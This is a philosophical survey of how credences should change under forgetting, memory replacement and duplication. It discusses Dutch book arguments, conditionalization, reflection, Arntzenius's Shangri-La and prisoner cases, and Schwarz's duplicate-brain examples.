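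The betting argument seems to count against the man who forgets his dinner. At dinner he would pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he eats spaghetti that evening. A year later he would sell the same ticket for about 10 cents. A bookmaker who sold it to him and then bought it back would make about 85 cents, whatever the man had eaten. Forgetting would be irrational if every sure loss were a sign of irrationality.

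Talbott answered that a sure loss is a sign of irrationality only in an explicit Dutch strategy, where the believer knows, when making each bet, the full set of bets that guarantees the loss. The football fan can be in this position, because knowing all three of her bets from the start gives her no new information about football.

The forgetter can't be led into a sure loss if he knows about the bets, because he could work out from them what he ate. Suppose the bookmaker offers him 10 cents for the ticket and admits that the sale would complete a losing set. That can only be true if the man paid more than 10 cents for it. If the bookmaker adds that the price was 95 cents, the man can infer that on the evening of the dinner, when he was in an excellent position to know, he was at least 95% sure he was having spaghetti. His credence rises to match, and he refuses to sell.

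### Deferring to the better-informed self

Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, builds a general account of learning and forgetting on this point. Christensen objects that any two people with different credences can suffer a sure loss between them. The objection also applies to one person before and after she learns something, so Bradley begins with learning.

Her credence that Monday will be cloudy is 0.5 on Sunday and 0.9 once she has seen the sky. If she bets against cloud on Sunday and on cloud on Monday, the two bets together can guarantee a loss, as in the cricket example. But if she had known on Sunday what odds she would consider fair on Monday, she would have realized that she was about to get evidence for cloud, raised her credence straight away and turned down the first bet.

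In Bradley's account, the worse-informed self defers to the better-informed one, so a learner defers to her later self and a forgetter to his earlier self. As a result, neither can fall victim to an explicit Dutch strategy. Bradley makes the same point with a bookmaker who knows no more than the believer. On Sunday, this bookmaker can't tell whether the learner's credence will go up or down, so he doesn't know which side of the first bet to offer her. A year after the dinner, he can't tell whether the forgetter's credence used to be higher or lower, so he doesn't know whether to offer to buy the ticket or sell him another.

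Unlike in the weather case, the man and the bookmaker both know at the table that the man's credence will fall, so the bookmaker can sell the ticket for 95 cents and plan to buy it back for 10. But to carry out the plan a year later, the bookmaker must have remembered it or made a note, and then he knows something that the man does not.

This answers the charge that the bets prove the man irrational. A bookmaker who remembers what was on the plate needs only one bet. He can buy a ticket on spaghetti from the man for 10 cents and collect $1, earning 90 cents instead of 85. He profits because he knows more than the man does, like the bookmaker who could foresee the clouds over the cricket.

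But the argument gives little support to the man's credence of 0.1. If he had chosen his credence a year later by throwing a dart at a board and had hit 0.7, a bookmaker who had also forgotten the dinner would still have no way to guarantee a profit, because he would not know which side of the bet to take. A credence of 0.1 is better than 0.7 because it matches how often the man eats spaghetti.

Bradley also suggests a definition of coherence over time, on which a person's earlier and later selves are coherent if they agree about which of them is in the better position to judge, and the other defers. For the forgetter, this has to mean being ready to defer, because he doesn't know what his earlier credence was until he gets a clue, such as the bookmaker's offer. Spohn (2023) defends a backward-looking counterpart of the reflection principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.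 Applied to the dinner, it would require the man's credence in S to be 0.95 on the supposition that it was 0.95 when he was eating. He can satisfy this requirement while his actual credence in S is 0.1.

Deference also explains the difference between Talbott's two cases. Suppose the drinker's credence that he could pass a driving test at midnight is 0.2 at eight o'clock and 0.9 shortly before midnight. His sober self thinks that his later self will be a bad judge, and his drunk self may think that the earlier one was too timid. If so, neither self defers to the other. He would sell a $1 ticket on passing the test for 20 cents and buy it back for 90 cents, even if he knew about both bets from the start.

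Bradley gives a similar example with a drug, and notes that the example works only if the later self has forgotten taking the drug. A conversion is a simpler example, because a convert may remember everything and still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The convert trusts their current judgement both before and after converting, which leaves them open to an explicit Dutch strategy.

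Bradley's paper mainly argues against philosophers who hold that a person has less evidence when more is at stake. They think a woman at the bottom of a Ferris wheel may have evidence that her seatbelt will hold, and lose that evidence at the top, where a fall would kill her. Bob Beddor defended this view by comparing her with someone who forgets. Bradley replies that the forgetter thinks his position has got worse and defers to his earlier self, whereas the woman must not defer to hers, because then she would feel free to lean out. So losing evidence does not by itself expose anyone to an explicit Dutch strategy.

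Bradley also doesn't think that every failure to defer is irrational. Someone may have good reason to expect to change her mind irrationally, and so refuse to defer to her later self, but then change her mind because she has learned something. She is incoherent over time by his definition, even though she has been rational throughout.

### Gaining and losing certainties

None of this provides a rule for setting credences after forgetting. The most cautious repair, in Titelbaum's *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008), is to apply conditionalization between two times only when the person is still certain at the later time of everything she was certain of at the earlier one. This restricted rule doesn't require the man to still be certain that he ate spaghetti, but it also doesn't constrain how his credences at dinner relate to his credences a year later.

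A year earlier, Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, had presented a rule that covers losses as well as gains, which he called Generalized Conditionalization:

Cr_earlier(A | everything gained) = Cr_later(A | everything lost)

"Everything gained" means all the claims the person is certain of at the later time but was not certain of earlier, and "everything lost" means all the claims she was certain of earlier but no longer is. Both conditional credences have to be defined. If she has lost nothing, the right-hand side is just her later credence in A, and the rule is ordinary conditionalization. If she has gained nothing, the rule is conditionalization run backwards.

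Wilson (2014), in his review of Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties*, explains the idea behind it. A person's credences should be the same whether he is certain of one thing and supposes another, or supposes the first and is certain of the second. Say the man forgets the meal but learns during the year that the shirt he wore went to the cleaner's the next morning. At the start of the meal, he was certain he was eating spaghetti. Supposing the shirt would go to the cleaner's the next morning, his credence that he would spill sauce on it was 0.8. A year later, he is certain the shirt went to the cleaner's but can only suppose that he ate spaghetti. On that supposition, his credence in a spill should also be 0.8. If he then finds a photograph of his plate and conditionalizes on what it shows, he will have the credence he would have had if he had never forgotten.

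But the rule does not yet give him a credence of 0.1 in S itself. If A is S, the left-hand side is 1 because he was certain of S at dinner, and the right-hand side is 1 because it is his credence in S on the supposition that S is true. So any credence in S between 0 and 1 would satisfy the rule.

To get 0.1, we have to compare his credence a year later with his credence before the meal. Suppose that at breakfast he had not decided what to cook, and his credence in spaghetti was 0.1. He became certain of S after breakfast and lost that certainty within the year, so he is not certain of S at either time. If he still knows everything he knew at breakfast, then under the rule he should start from his breakfast credence and conditionalize on whatever he has learned since and still knows. If none of that bears on the meal, his credence should be 0.1.

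A forgetter should not always go back to the credence he had before he learned the thing he has forgotten, because he may also have forgotten other things he knew then. Suppose he knew on the morning of the dinner that there was nothing in the house except pasta, and so gave spaghetti a credence of 0.6. A year later he no longer remembers this, and it would be a mistake to go back to 0.6, because Generalized Conditionalization requires that credence only on the supposition that there was nothing but pasta in the house. At every moment in his past, he may have known something he has since forgotten, in which case he can't safely return to any of his old credences.

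An ur-prior avoids this difficulty because it is a hypothetical set of credences that comes before all evidence. The man's credences at any time should be the ones he gets by conditionalizing the ur-prior on everything he is certain of then. At dinner he is certain of what is on his plate, so his credence in S is 1. A year later he is certain of his eating habits but not of what was on the plate, so his credence is 0.1. According to Wilson, Generalized Conditionalization gives essentially the same results as this method if any body of evidence permits only one set of credences, an assumption on which Titelbaum takes no position. The method handles the dinner easily, but nobody has ever had the credences in an ur-prior. To know that it assigns 0.1 to spaghetti given the man's habits, we must already have judged that those habits support a credence of 0.1.

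Spohn's rule for forgetting takes the new credence in S as given and uses Jeffrey's formula to work out what else should change. Suppose that at the start of the meal the man is 99% sure of S, and that his credence in spilling sauce is 0.3 given spaghetti and 0.05 given anything else. His overall credence in a spill is then just under 0.3. If he forgets the meal and his credence in S falls to 0.1, the formula keeps the two conditional credences as they were and gives

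0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075

The rule doesn't apply if he was completely certain of S, because he then had no defined credence in a spill given "not S". Spohn supports the rule mainly by arguing that someone who can't help forgetting should change as little else as possible. He doubts that the betting argument for Jeffrey's rule also works for forgetting, since people would be wary of bets whose conditions they expect to forget.

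Spohn also points out that forgetting can make someone more certain. Yesterday a man was unsure whether his bus left at ten or eleven. Today he has forgotten that ten was a possibility, remembers only eleven, and is sure of it. Under Generalized Conditionalization, this is a gained certainty, so he complies by conditionalizing on "the bus leaves at eleven", as if he had read the timetable. Conditionalizing an ur-prior on his present certainties gives the same result. We could avoid this by conditionalizing the ur-prior on his evidence instead and denying that he has good evidence for eleven. We would then need a way to tell which of his apparent memories count as evidence, which is even harder if someone may have replaced his memories.

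## Two roads to Shangri-La

In 2003 Arntzenius described a traveller who, unlike the man who forgot his dinner, loses no memories, and he argued that her credence should still fall from 1 to 1/2.

Two roads lead to Shangri-La, one by the mountains and one by the sea. By law, people may enter only if they will not know, once inside, which road they took. The guardians toss a fair coin to choose the traveller's road. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and keeps her memories of the journey for good. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and as she enters the city the guardians replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. She knows all this before she sets out.

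Suppose the coin lands heads. Her credence in heads was 1/2 before the toss, and it rises to 1 when she sees the mountains along the road. Once she is through the gate, she remembers mountains, but she would also remember them if she had come by the sea. Her only remaining evidence is that the coin was fair, so Arntzenius concluded that her credence in heads should return to 1/2.

Conditionalization forbids this, because it can never lower a credence of 1. Even if she were slightly less than certain on the road, conditionalization would not bring her to 1/2, since she finds nothing at the gate that suggests she came by sea. She also violates reflection. On the mountain road she knows that her credence in heads will soon be 1/2, so reflection would already require her to doubt that she is looking at mountains.

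### Two histories and one memory

Arntzenius traces the problem to two different histories that end in the same experience. On the road, the traveller can tell from what she sees whether the coin landed heads or tails. Once she passes the gate, nothing she sees or remembers can tell her which. If the coin landed heads, the guardians left her memory alone. But she knows they would have replaced it if the coin had landed tails, so she can no longer use it as evidence.

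Arntzenius also noted that the case generalizes to devices that work only some of the time. Suppose the guardians' device works on a sea traveller with probability p and otherwise leaves her memories alone. For someone who arrives remembering mountains, the credence in heads should be

(1/2) / (1/2 + p/2) = 1 / (1 + p)

With p = 1 this is 1/2, and with p = 0.1 it is about 0.91. In ordinary life p is close to 0, so people can usually trust what they remember.

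Van Fraassen suggested that the traveller's credence should become vague in the city, covering a range of values instead of settling on 1/2. This could save a weaker form of reflection, which requires only that her present credence fall within the range she expects to have later. Arntzenius replied with a case in which two travellers make the journey together, but only one looks out of the window. The one who doesn't look has had credence 1/2 in heads all along, and arriving in the city gives her no reason to make it vague. Once they are inside, the one who looked knows nothing about the coin that her companion doesn't, so her credence should be 1/2 too.

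This is a good answer to van Fraassen, but it assumes that two people with the same current evidence should have the same credence, whatever one of them knew an hour ago. Anyone who thinks the traveller should stay certain will reject that assumption.

In *Identity failure, functional forgetting and bogus stopping*, McCutcheon (2012) defended conditionalization against Arntzenius's paper as a whole. A defender could say that the mountain traveller does lose evidence at the gate, because a memory she can't rely on is no more use to her than one she has lost. Titelbaum's restricted rule, which applies only while a person keeps all her certainties, would then not apply to her. But it would also not apply if she had stopped being certain of heads halfway along the mountain road for no reason, so we would still need to know when giving up a certainty is reasonable.

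### Belief one moment at a time

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, agrees with Arntzenius about the traveller and thinks that conditionalization should be rejected. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden claims that what a person ought to believe now does not directly depend on what she believes at other times, and that she should treat her own past or future beliefs as she would treat other people's. Sarah Moss, who calls this kind of view time-slice epistemology, reads conditionalization as a rule about a single moment, not literally as a rule about what to believe later given what one believed earlier.

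The view seems to excuse people who change their minds for no reason. Hedden's first example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches to a different interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a group of physicists at a conference who hold a dozen different interpretations don't. This suggests that a person has to agree with himself over time in a way that he need not agree with others. Hedden attributes the difference to evidence. Frank's evidence stays the same, so his beliefs should too, while the physicists presumably have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, they would have to agree too.

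The explanation works only if a body of evidence supports just one set of credences. If the evidence about quantum mechanics permits several, Frank's credences might be permissible at every hour of the day, and then Hedden has no objection to him.

The first of Hedden's two general arguments for his view comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman and vaporizes her body, and at the same moment exact copies of her appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she has become both of the new people, one of them or neither. If the woman in Los Angeles then learns something, conditionalization ties her response to the New York woman's credences only if the two are the same person. Hedden finds it absurd that she should have to settle a question in metaphysics before she can respond to what she has learned. He also objects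 to replacing identity with psychological continuity, because continuity comes in degrees, which are hard to build into the formula, and because he sees no reason why continuity with some earlier person should bear on what is true.

The second argument relies on a mild form of internalism, the view that what someone should believe depends on her own perspective. Hedden takes her perspective to consist of her present mental state. The traveller's present state includes an apparent memory of mountains, but it doesn't include the view she had from the road. An opponent could reply that she still knows she came by the mountains, and that knowing is a mental state too. Hedden thinks she loses this knowledge at the gate, because her belief could so easily have been false. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have had the same belief after a journey by the sea.

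Hedden also has an answer to the bets against the football fan. He would compare her earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. With a cent added to each deal, the fan's earlier self expects to do best by buying the tickets, and her later self expects to do best by selling. Yet both would prefer making no deals to making all of them. Two prisoners can end up badly off without either being irrational, and Hedden sees no reason to judge two time-slices differently. His argument develops Christensen's comparison with Ann and Ben. A time-slice theorist can still criticize the fan's plan, because it already contains a conflict on the day she announces it.

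### Norms that bind across time

Carr (2015), in *Don't stop believing*, argues that some rational norms link a person's beliefs at different times. One of her examples is a man with firm views about whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that should make him less confident, but he involuntarily drops it from his mind and stays as confident as before. His beliefs may fit the evidence he has at each moment, but discarding evidence is a standard example of irrationality. Doing it involuntarily doesn't excuse him, because cognitive biases are also involuntary and still count as irrational.

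Carr also describes someone whose beliefs change at random every minute. Asked where she is from, this person says Orlando, then Paris a minute later, then Guelph. Her beliefs are coherent at every moment and fit her current experiences. A time-slice theorist could say that her evidence must be changing too. Carr replies that if her evidence is what she knows, it may be changing only because she irrationally stops believing things she knew. If her evidence is her present experience, the theory would make nearly everyone irrational, because present experience cannot support most of what anyone believes at a given moment. Defenders of the theory make the same objection to conditionalization.

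A further argument relies on a theory in the philosophy of mind, which holds that a person's beliefs at a moment are whichever ones make best sense of how she is disposed to behave. If the theory is right, she can never be incoherent at a single moment, so any incoherence must be spread over time. Someone who rejects the theory can ignore this argument, but the other two don't depend on it.

Carr does not want to blame people for forgetting. She compares someone who forgets to a man in a tinfoil hat who can't stop believing contradictions. He is doing his best but falls short of an ideal. Norms for people who fall short can work like traffic laws. Drivers should not get speeding tickets, but those who do should pay them, and those who don't pay should go to their court hearing. In the same way, someone who can't be coherent over time should at least be coherent now.

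Carr also allows that losing information might sometimes be rational. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, with a 3/4 chance of landing heads if it is biased. A woman learns that it landed heads, which raises her credence in bias to 0.6. Her colleague learns whether it is biased but not how it landed. A device can replace her credences with his, so she would gain his knowledge and lose her own. If she keeps her credences, her expected squared error is 0 about how the coin landed and 0.24 about whether it is biased. If she takes his, her expected squared error is 0 about whether it is biased and 0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.14, about how it landed. She therefore expects the replacement to make her more accurate, though it violates conditionalization. Carr doesn't decide whether to call the replacement merely practical or to loosen the rule.

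She suggests a looser rule, that people should change their credences only by updating on new evidence. She thinks Shangri-La is a problem for conditionalization but not for this rule. That is hard to accept, since at the gate the traveller finds exactly what she expected. If nothing she learns there counts as new evidence, the looser rule, like conditionalization, forbids her to lower her credence in heads.

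Time-slice theorists have a problem too, because they need a rule for single moments to replace conditionalization. *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell 2025) argues that the most promising attempts so far are unsuccessful, and sketches a new one.

### Planning for the gate

The dispute about the traveller becomes clearer if we ask what she should plan to believe. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz supposes that she can choose in advance how her credence will change at the gate, but that the gate removes any influence of her earlier beliefs about the road. She will therefore arrive with the same credence in heads, x, whichever way she came.

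If she makes the plan before the toss, her expected squared error is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x² = 1/4 + (x − 1/2)²

which is lowest when x is 1/2. If she makes it on the mountain road, she is certain of heads, and her expected error is just (1 − x)², which is lowest when x is 1. Both plans are about the same moment in the city, and each is the best one for the information she has when she makes it. Schwarz accepts that before the toss she can foresee rejecting her plan as soon as she knows the road.

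Arntzenius's answer is therefore the best policy until the traveller knows which road she is taking, after which the best policy is to stay certain. Schwarz suggests judging whether a response is rational without using facts that only experience could supply, such as how the coin landed. By that standard, a traveller who came by the mountains should become unsure of her route once she is in the city, although an ideal believer would keep her knowledge. Oddly, this means that while she is on the mountain road she should plan to be irrational. Schwarz also thinks that if she stays certain, she will still know that she came by the mountains, despite having no evidence for it. Hedden thinks she no longer knows.

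Schwarz had defended staying certain more directly in a talk, *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. He compared two robots that pick up tennis balls and put them in baskets. The Conservative robot keeps the location of a basket in its register until it detects something that conflicts with that location. The Cartesian robot replaces the contents of its register at every instant with whatever its sensors detect then, so it loses the basket's location as soon as it turns towards a ball. The Conservative robot will do the job better, so Schwarz concluded that keeping a belief without present evidence for it need not be irrational.

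A reader of the talk asked why the contents of the register don't count as present evidence. If they do, the Conservative robot is following its present evidence after all, and so is anyone who relies on a belief whose source she has forgotten. To answer this, Schwarz needed a case where the stored belief doesn't help settle the question.

### A duplicate of one's own brain

*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) describes such a case. On Monday a man who is confident that he is not a brain in a vat starts building an exact duplicate of his own brain in a vat. On Friday he switches the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences, apparent memories and inclinations to judge as he does. It also has the same stored beliefs, so he can't use his own to work out which of the two he is.

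Schwarz argues from three premises that the man's Friday evidence is neutral. The first, Copies, is that his evidence makes it highly probable that the world contains two live copies of his brain, one in a vat and one in an ordinary body, and that he is in one of those two positions. The second, Moderate Internalism, is that if two positions in the same world are alike from the inside, his evidence is compatible with both or with neither. The third, Self-Locating Indifference, is that if his evidence is compatible with two positions in the same world, it makes them equally probable. Together they imply that the probability that he is an ordinary man, given his evidence, is about 1/2.

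Evidentialists hold that people should proportion their beliefs to their evidence, so those who accept the premises must say the man should become unsure whether he is the brain in the vat. Adam Elga defended a similar conclusion in 2004 about Dr Evil, who learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and his surroundings. Schwarz thinks both men should stay confident, and gives four arguments.

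The first argument appeals to what Schwarz calls the conservative principle. Suppose a proposition A is certain not to change its truth value, and a person's credence in A is independent of whether she is about to learn E. If she then learns E and nothing else, her credence in A should stay the same. Schwarz allows exceptions, such as for people who have reason to doubt their own rationality or who acquire new concepts, but none applies to the builder. The builder knew on Monday that there would be a duplicate by Friday, and he did not see this as a reason to doubt that he was, and would remain, an ordinary man.

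The second argument is about accuracy. If the builder becomes unsure which of the two he is, he also becomes unsure whether he was ever a child and where he went to school. He can foresee on Monday that following his evidence will make his credences less accurate.

For the third argument, suppose he duplicates his whole body and the room around it. On Monday he pays a bookmaker $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if he once went to school. By Saturday his credence that he went to school is about 1/2, so he sells the ticket for $0.60, a loss of $0.30. The bookmaker doesn't have to know which man is the original, because the bookmaker can make both men an equivalent offer by selling each a $0.40 ticket that pays $1 if its holder never went to school.

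The second way of making the offer also blocks the reply that the man should foresee the trap and refuse the first ticket. On Saturday he will pay $0.40 for the second ticket whether or not he bought the first, because by then he will think it is worth about $0.50. If he refuses the first ticket, he will lose $0.40 instead of $0.30.

Schwarz's fourth argument is that the evidentialist could make himself believe whatever he liked. Suppose a man has a lump in his neck that may be cancer or a harmless cyst. He has 100 duplicates made of himself, each with a lump known to be a cyst. If he then gives equal credence to being each of the 101 people, he will be at least 99% confident that his lump is harmless. Making the duplicates has no bearing on his health, and evidentialism is supposed to prevent this kind of wishful thinking.

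### Evidence that depends on the past

An evidentialist can reject one of the three premises by holding that evidence always counts against being a brain in a vat, even when there is one in the next room. If the evidence favours his being the ordinary man by 100 to 1, his credence on Friday that he is the ordinary man should be about 99%. But on Monday he may have been more than 99% sure that he was about to build the brain. By the conservative principle, he should still be that sure on Friday that he once had this intention. The brain in the vat never had it, so he should be more than 99% sure that he is not the brain.

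Saying that evidence rules out vats would not solve the problem, because the duplicate could be an ordinary man in a duplicate kitchen. Schwarz also imagines aliens who make a copy of Earth and, ten years later, turn everyone on the original planet into a brain in a vat. Someone who knows the plan and has kept track of the date should by then be confident that he is a brain in a vat. A bias against vats would only increase the conflict between his evidence and the conservative principle.

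The evidentialist needs evidence that depends directly on a person's past. One could say that the builder remembers going to school, while the duplicate only seems to remember it, and that only genuine memories are evidence. The mountain traveller could then stay certain of heads, because her memory of the mountains is genuine.

Schwarz answers with a case in which one of three chests contains a treasure. A woman begins with credence 1/3 that it is in each chest. She sees inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday, and nobody opens the blue one. If she sees the treasure, an experimenter puts her overnight into the state she would have been in if the chest had been empty. By Wednesday she seems to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

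Suppose only genuine memories count as evidence. If the treasure is in the blue chest, both her memories are genuine, and her credence in blue should be close to 1. If it is in the red chest, only her memory of the empty green chest is genuine, which rules out green and leaves red and blue at 1/2 each. If it is in the green chest, her credence in blue should also be 1/2. So her credence in blue should rise from 1/3 wherever the treasure is, and she can know this on Sunday. A bookmaker could sell her a $1 ticket on "not blue" for $0.67 on Sunday and buy it back for $0.50 or less on Wednesday.

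The example is also a problem for Schwarz's own side. To retain what she learned, the woman would have to be confident on Wednesday in whichever chest held the treasure. No reliable disposition could achieve that, because her state on Wednesday can't depend on what she saw. Schwarz's preferred answer is that she should prepare for the erasure by updating as if she learned nothing, which leaves her at 1/3 for each chest. The same reasoning would give the mountain traveller a credence of 1/2 in heads if her state after the gate can't depend on which road she took. This is also Arntzenius's answer, but Schwarz's reasoning reaches it without assuming that only present evidence matters.

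Schwarz therefore adds a case in which nobody erases any memories. A machine can divide one person into 99 exact copies. A woman and her friend Pedro fall asleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin with a 99% chance of heads. If it lands heads, he divides Pedro, and the 99 Pedros and the woman wake up in 100 identical rooms. If it lands tails, he divides the woman, and 99 of her and one Pedro wake up there. Someone wakes up and can tell that she is not a Pedro. How confident should she be in heads?

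Before she fell asleep her credence was 0.99. Her evidence now includes that she is one of the 100 people and not a Pedro, and the probability of this is 0.01 given heads and 0.99 given tails. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of heads is

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

So an evidentialist should go from 0.99 to 0.5. Schwarz says she should stay at 0.99, because she knew she would wake up in such a room whichever way the coin landed. Appealing to genuine memory doesn't help the evidentialist. If the copies don't count as the same woman, and so can't genuinely remember her life, then having a genuine memory would prove that the coin landed heads, and her credence should be 1, which nobody wants either.

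### What the evidentialist can reply

The simplest reply is that the builder has lost information, and people who lose information naturally become less accurate and lose bets. Schwarz answers that nothing forces the builder to lose it. Unlike the woman with the chests, he can keep believing what he believed on Monday, and the only drawback is that his beliefs no longer match his evidence.

An evidentialist may also deny that Monday's beliefs should constrain Friday's. The builder has to decide what to believe now, and he may see no reason to favour a credence just because he used to have it. Schwarz thinks this misunderstands conditionalization, which he takes to govern how a state of mind develops, not a choice the believer makes afterwards. A person can follow such a rule without being able to consult her old credences. If someone watches a friend put two apples into an empty box and take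 one out, she should believe that one is left, and Schwarz thinks we can't explain why without linking her present beliefs to her earlier ones. A time-slice theorist would say that what she should believe depends on whether she still remembers the two apples. Schwarz accepts that forgetting may be reasonable for people with limited memories, but holds that an ideal believer would never forget.

A better reply for the evidentialist is to ask whose accuracy and whose money we are counting. On Saturday the duplicate also buys the bookmaker's second ticket for $0.40. He never went to school, so he collects $1 and gains $0.60. The original loses $0.30, so together they gain $0.30. Schwarz concedes that the bookmaker may not profit, but says his argument needs only the original's loss. But on Saturday neither man knows that he is the original. If the bookmaker told one of them that the sale would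 complete a losing set, that man could infer that he was the one who had bought a ticket on Monday, and he would refuse, much as the man who forgot his dinner would. The bets are therefore not an explicit Dutch strategy.

The argument from accuracy has the same weakness. If each man has credence x that he is the original, the original's squared error is (1 − x)² and the duplicate's is x². The original's error is lowest when x is 1, but the sum of the two errors is lowest when x is 1/2. Staying confident makes the original more accurate, but the duplicate reasons in the same way and so is confident of something false.

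Arntzenius's own duplication case fits this pattern. A perfect duplicate of someone will be made only if a fair coin lands tails. Arntzenius argued that her credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. She may be the only person after heads, the original after tails or the duplicate after tails, and treating these three possibilities as equally probable gives 1/3. Self-Locating Indifference alone does not require this, because it applies only to positions in the same world and would also permit credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The case with Pedro avoids this complication, because 100 people wake up however the coin lands.

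In Shangri-La the traveller's credence returns to where it was before the toss, so nobody could have predicted on the day before she left that it would be lower in the city. Here the fall to 1/3 is predictable. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket on heads for $0.50 beforehand and buy it back from the original for about $0.33. But the credence with the lowest expected error again depends on how many people we count:

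| Case | Claim | Counting one person per outcome | Counting every copy of the believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate brain | "I am the ordinary man" | close to 1 (the original) | 1/2 |
| Arntzenius's duplicate | heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Division with Pedro | heads | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The conservative answers are in the third column and the evidentialist ones in the fourth. We can't use expected accuracy to choose between the two sides until we decide whose errors to count. In the case with Pedro, for example, the expected total error for a credence of y in heads is 0.99 × (1 − y)² + 0.01 × 99 × y². The two outcomes get equal weight because 99 women have the same error after tails. According to Schwarz, the answer to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle also depends on whether we accept norms that bind across time.

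For the brain in the vat, counting only the original seems reasonable, since the builder's beliefs on Monday developed into his own beliefs on Friday and the duplicate merely resembles him. Schwarz admits that this is not obvious, and he suggests making the duplicate by randomly altering copies of someone else's brain until one of them matches. But in the case with Pedro, he needs all 99 women to continue the beliefs of the woman who fell asleep. Otherwise she could infer just from waking up that the coin had landed heads. He says that the answer in each case depends on which states of mind develop from which, not on who is the same person as whom. That removes Hedden's complaint that a believer would first have to settle the metaphysics of identity, but Schwarz grants that it can be hard to say whether one state of mind developed from another.

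## A prisoner without a clock

A person with perfect memory can violate conditionalization by watching a clock. When it reads 6:00, she is certain that it is 6:00, and a minute later she is certain that it is 6:01. Like the professor waiting for his meeting, she has only kept up with the time, but she has given up a certainty, which conditionalization forbids.

She also violates the reflection principle, because at 6:00 she can foresee that she will later be certain it is 6:01, but she isn't certain of that yet. Schwarz makes the same point with rain in *Posts on: Self Location*. Someone who sees dark clouds gathering may know that she will soon believe "it is raining", but she shouldn't believe it while it is still dry.

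In a case from Arntzenius's 2003 paper, a prisoner's uncertainty about the time affects his credence about how a coin landed, even though the result doesn't change from hour to hour. The case makes it harder to defend conditionalization by treating beliefs about the present moment as an exception and keeping the rule for everything else.

### The light that is still on

Early in the evening, a jailer tells a prisoner that a fair coin has been tossed. The light in his cell will go off at midnight if the coin landed heads and stay on all night if it landed tails. The prisoner has no clock, and his sense of time is imperfect.

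At 11:30 the light is on, and the prisoner thinks it is probably not midnight yet. Suppose that, if he ignored the light, he would give a credence of 0.2 to midnight having passed. He would then give 0.5 to tails, 0.4 to heads before midnight and 0.1 to heads after midnight. The light rules out the last of these, so his credence in heads is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44

and his credence in tails has risen to 0.56. That is a reasonable response to what he can see. To anyone who thinks midnight may have passed, a light that is still on is some evidence of tails.

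But he could have predicted the change at the start of the evening. He knew that the light would be on at 11:30 however the coin had landed, and that by then he would be unable to rule out that midnight had passed. So he was sure that his credence in heads at 11:30 would be below 1/2. Under Reflection, he should have lowered his credence immediately, although all he knew about the coin was that it was fair. He didn't expect to be drunk, as Delia did, or to forget anything, as the man who ate spaghetti did.

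### Two clocks an hour apart

Arntzenius credits John Collins with a version of the case that has exact numbers. The prisoner's cell contains two clocks that run at the right speed, but clock A initially reads 6:00 and clock B 7:00. He knows that one is right and gives each a credence of 1/2. Together with the two outcomes of the coin toss, this makes four possibilities, each with credence 1/4.

Suppose it is really 11:30. If clock A is right, the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, and the light is on. The prisoner can rule out only that clock B is right and the coin landed heads, because the light would then have gone off half an hour ago. Three possibilities remain, and the coin landed heads in one of them, so his credence in heads is 1/3. If clock B is right, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30. Midnight is still to come by either clock, so he can rule out nothing, and his credence in heads is 1/2.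 At the start of the evening, the average credence he expects to have at 11:30 is

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12

This is less than 1/2, so he violates reflection. But the prisoner can't tell when it is 11:30, though he can tell when clock A reads 11:30. Comparing his credences at that moment gives a different result.

| Possibility (1/4 each) | Light at 11:30 | Credence in heads at 11:30 | True time when clock A reads 11:30 | Light at that moment | Credence in heads at that moment |
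|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right, heads | on | 1/3 | 11:30 | on | 1/3 |
| A right, tails | on | 1/3 | 11:30 | on | 1/3 |
| B right, heads | on | 1/2 | 12:30 | off | 1 |
| B right, tails | on | 1/2 | 12:30 | on | 1/3 |
| Average | | 5/12 | | | 1/2 |

When clock A reads 11:30, the light is off in one of the four possibilities, and the prisoner is then certain of heads. In the other three, his credence in heads is 1/3. His average credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the credence he started with.

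The average falls short of 1/2 at 11:30 because we chose that moment by the true time, which the prisoner doesn't know. The light is always on then, so the average leaves out every situation in which he would have found it off and become certain of heads. At 12:30, the light is off in both heads possibilities, so his credence in heads is 1. If the coin landed tails, his credence in heads is 0 when clock A is right and 1/3 when clock B is right. The average is now 7/12, as far above 1/2 as it was below at 11:30.

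So a believer's present credence should match the average of her later ones only if the comparison uses a moment she will recognize when it comes. This also applies to the prisoner without clocks. Suppose that once every evening he has the feeling that goes with a credence of 0.2 that midnight has passed, and that the feeling doesn't depend on the coin. He expects to find the light off at that moment with probability 0.1, in which case his credence in heads will be 1, and on with probability 0.9, in which case it will be 0.44. The average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.44, or 1/2.

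### A bookmaker with a watch

The expected fall at 11:30 looks like an opportunity for a bookmaker. In Collins's version, he could sell the prisoner a ticket that pays $1 on heads for $0.50 at the start of the evening, then buy it back when an accurate watch reads 11:30. If clock A is right, he buys it back for about $0.33 and makes $0.17. If clock B is right, he buys it back for $0.50 and makes nothing. To guarantee a profit, he also makes a side bet at the start that he pays the prisoner about $0.08 if clock A is right and the prisoner pays him the same if clock B is right. The prisoner considers this bet fair, but he ends up losing about $0.08 whichever clock is right.

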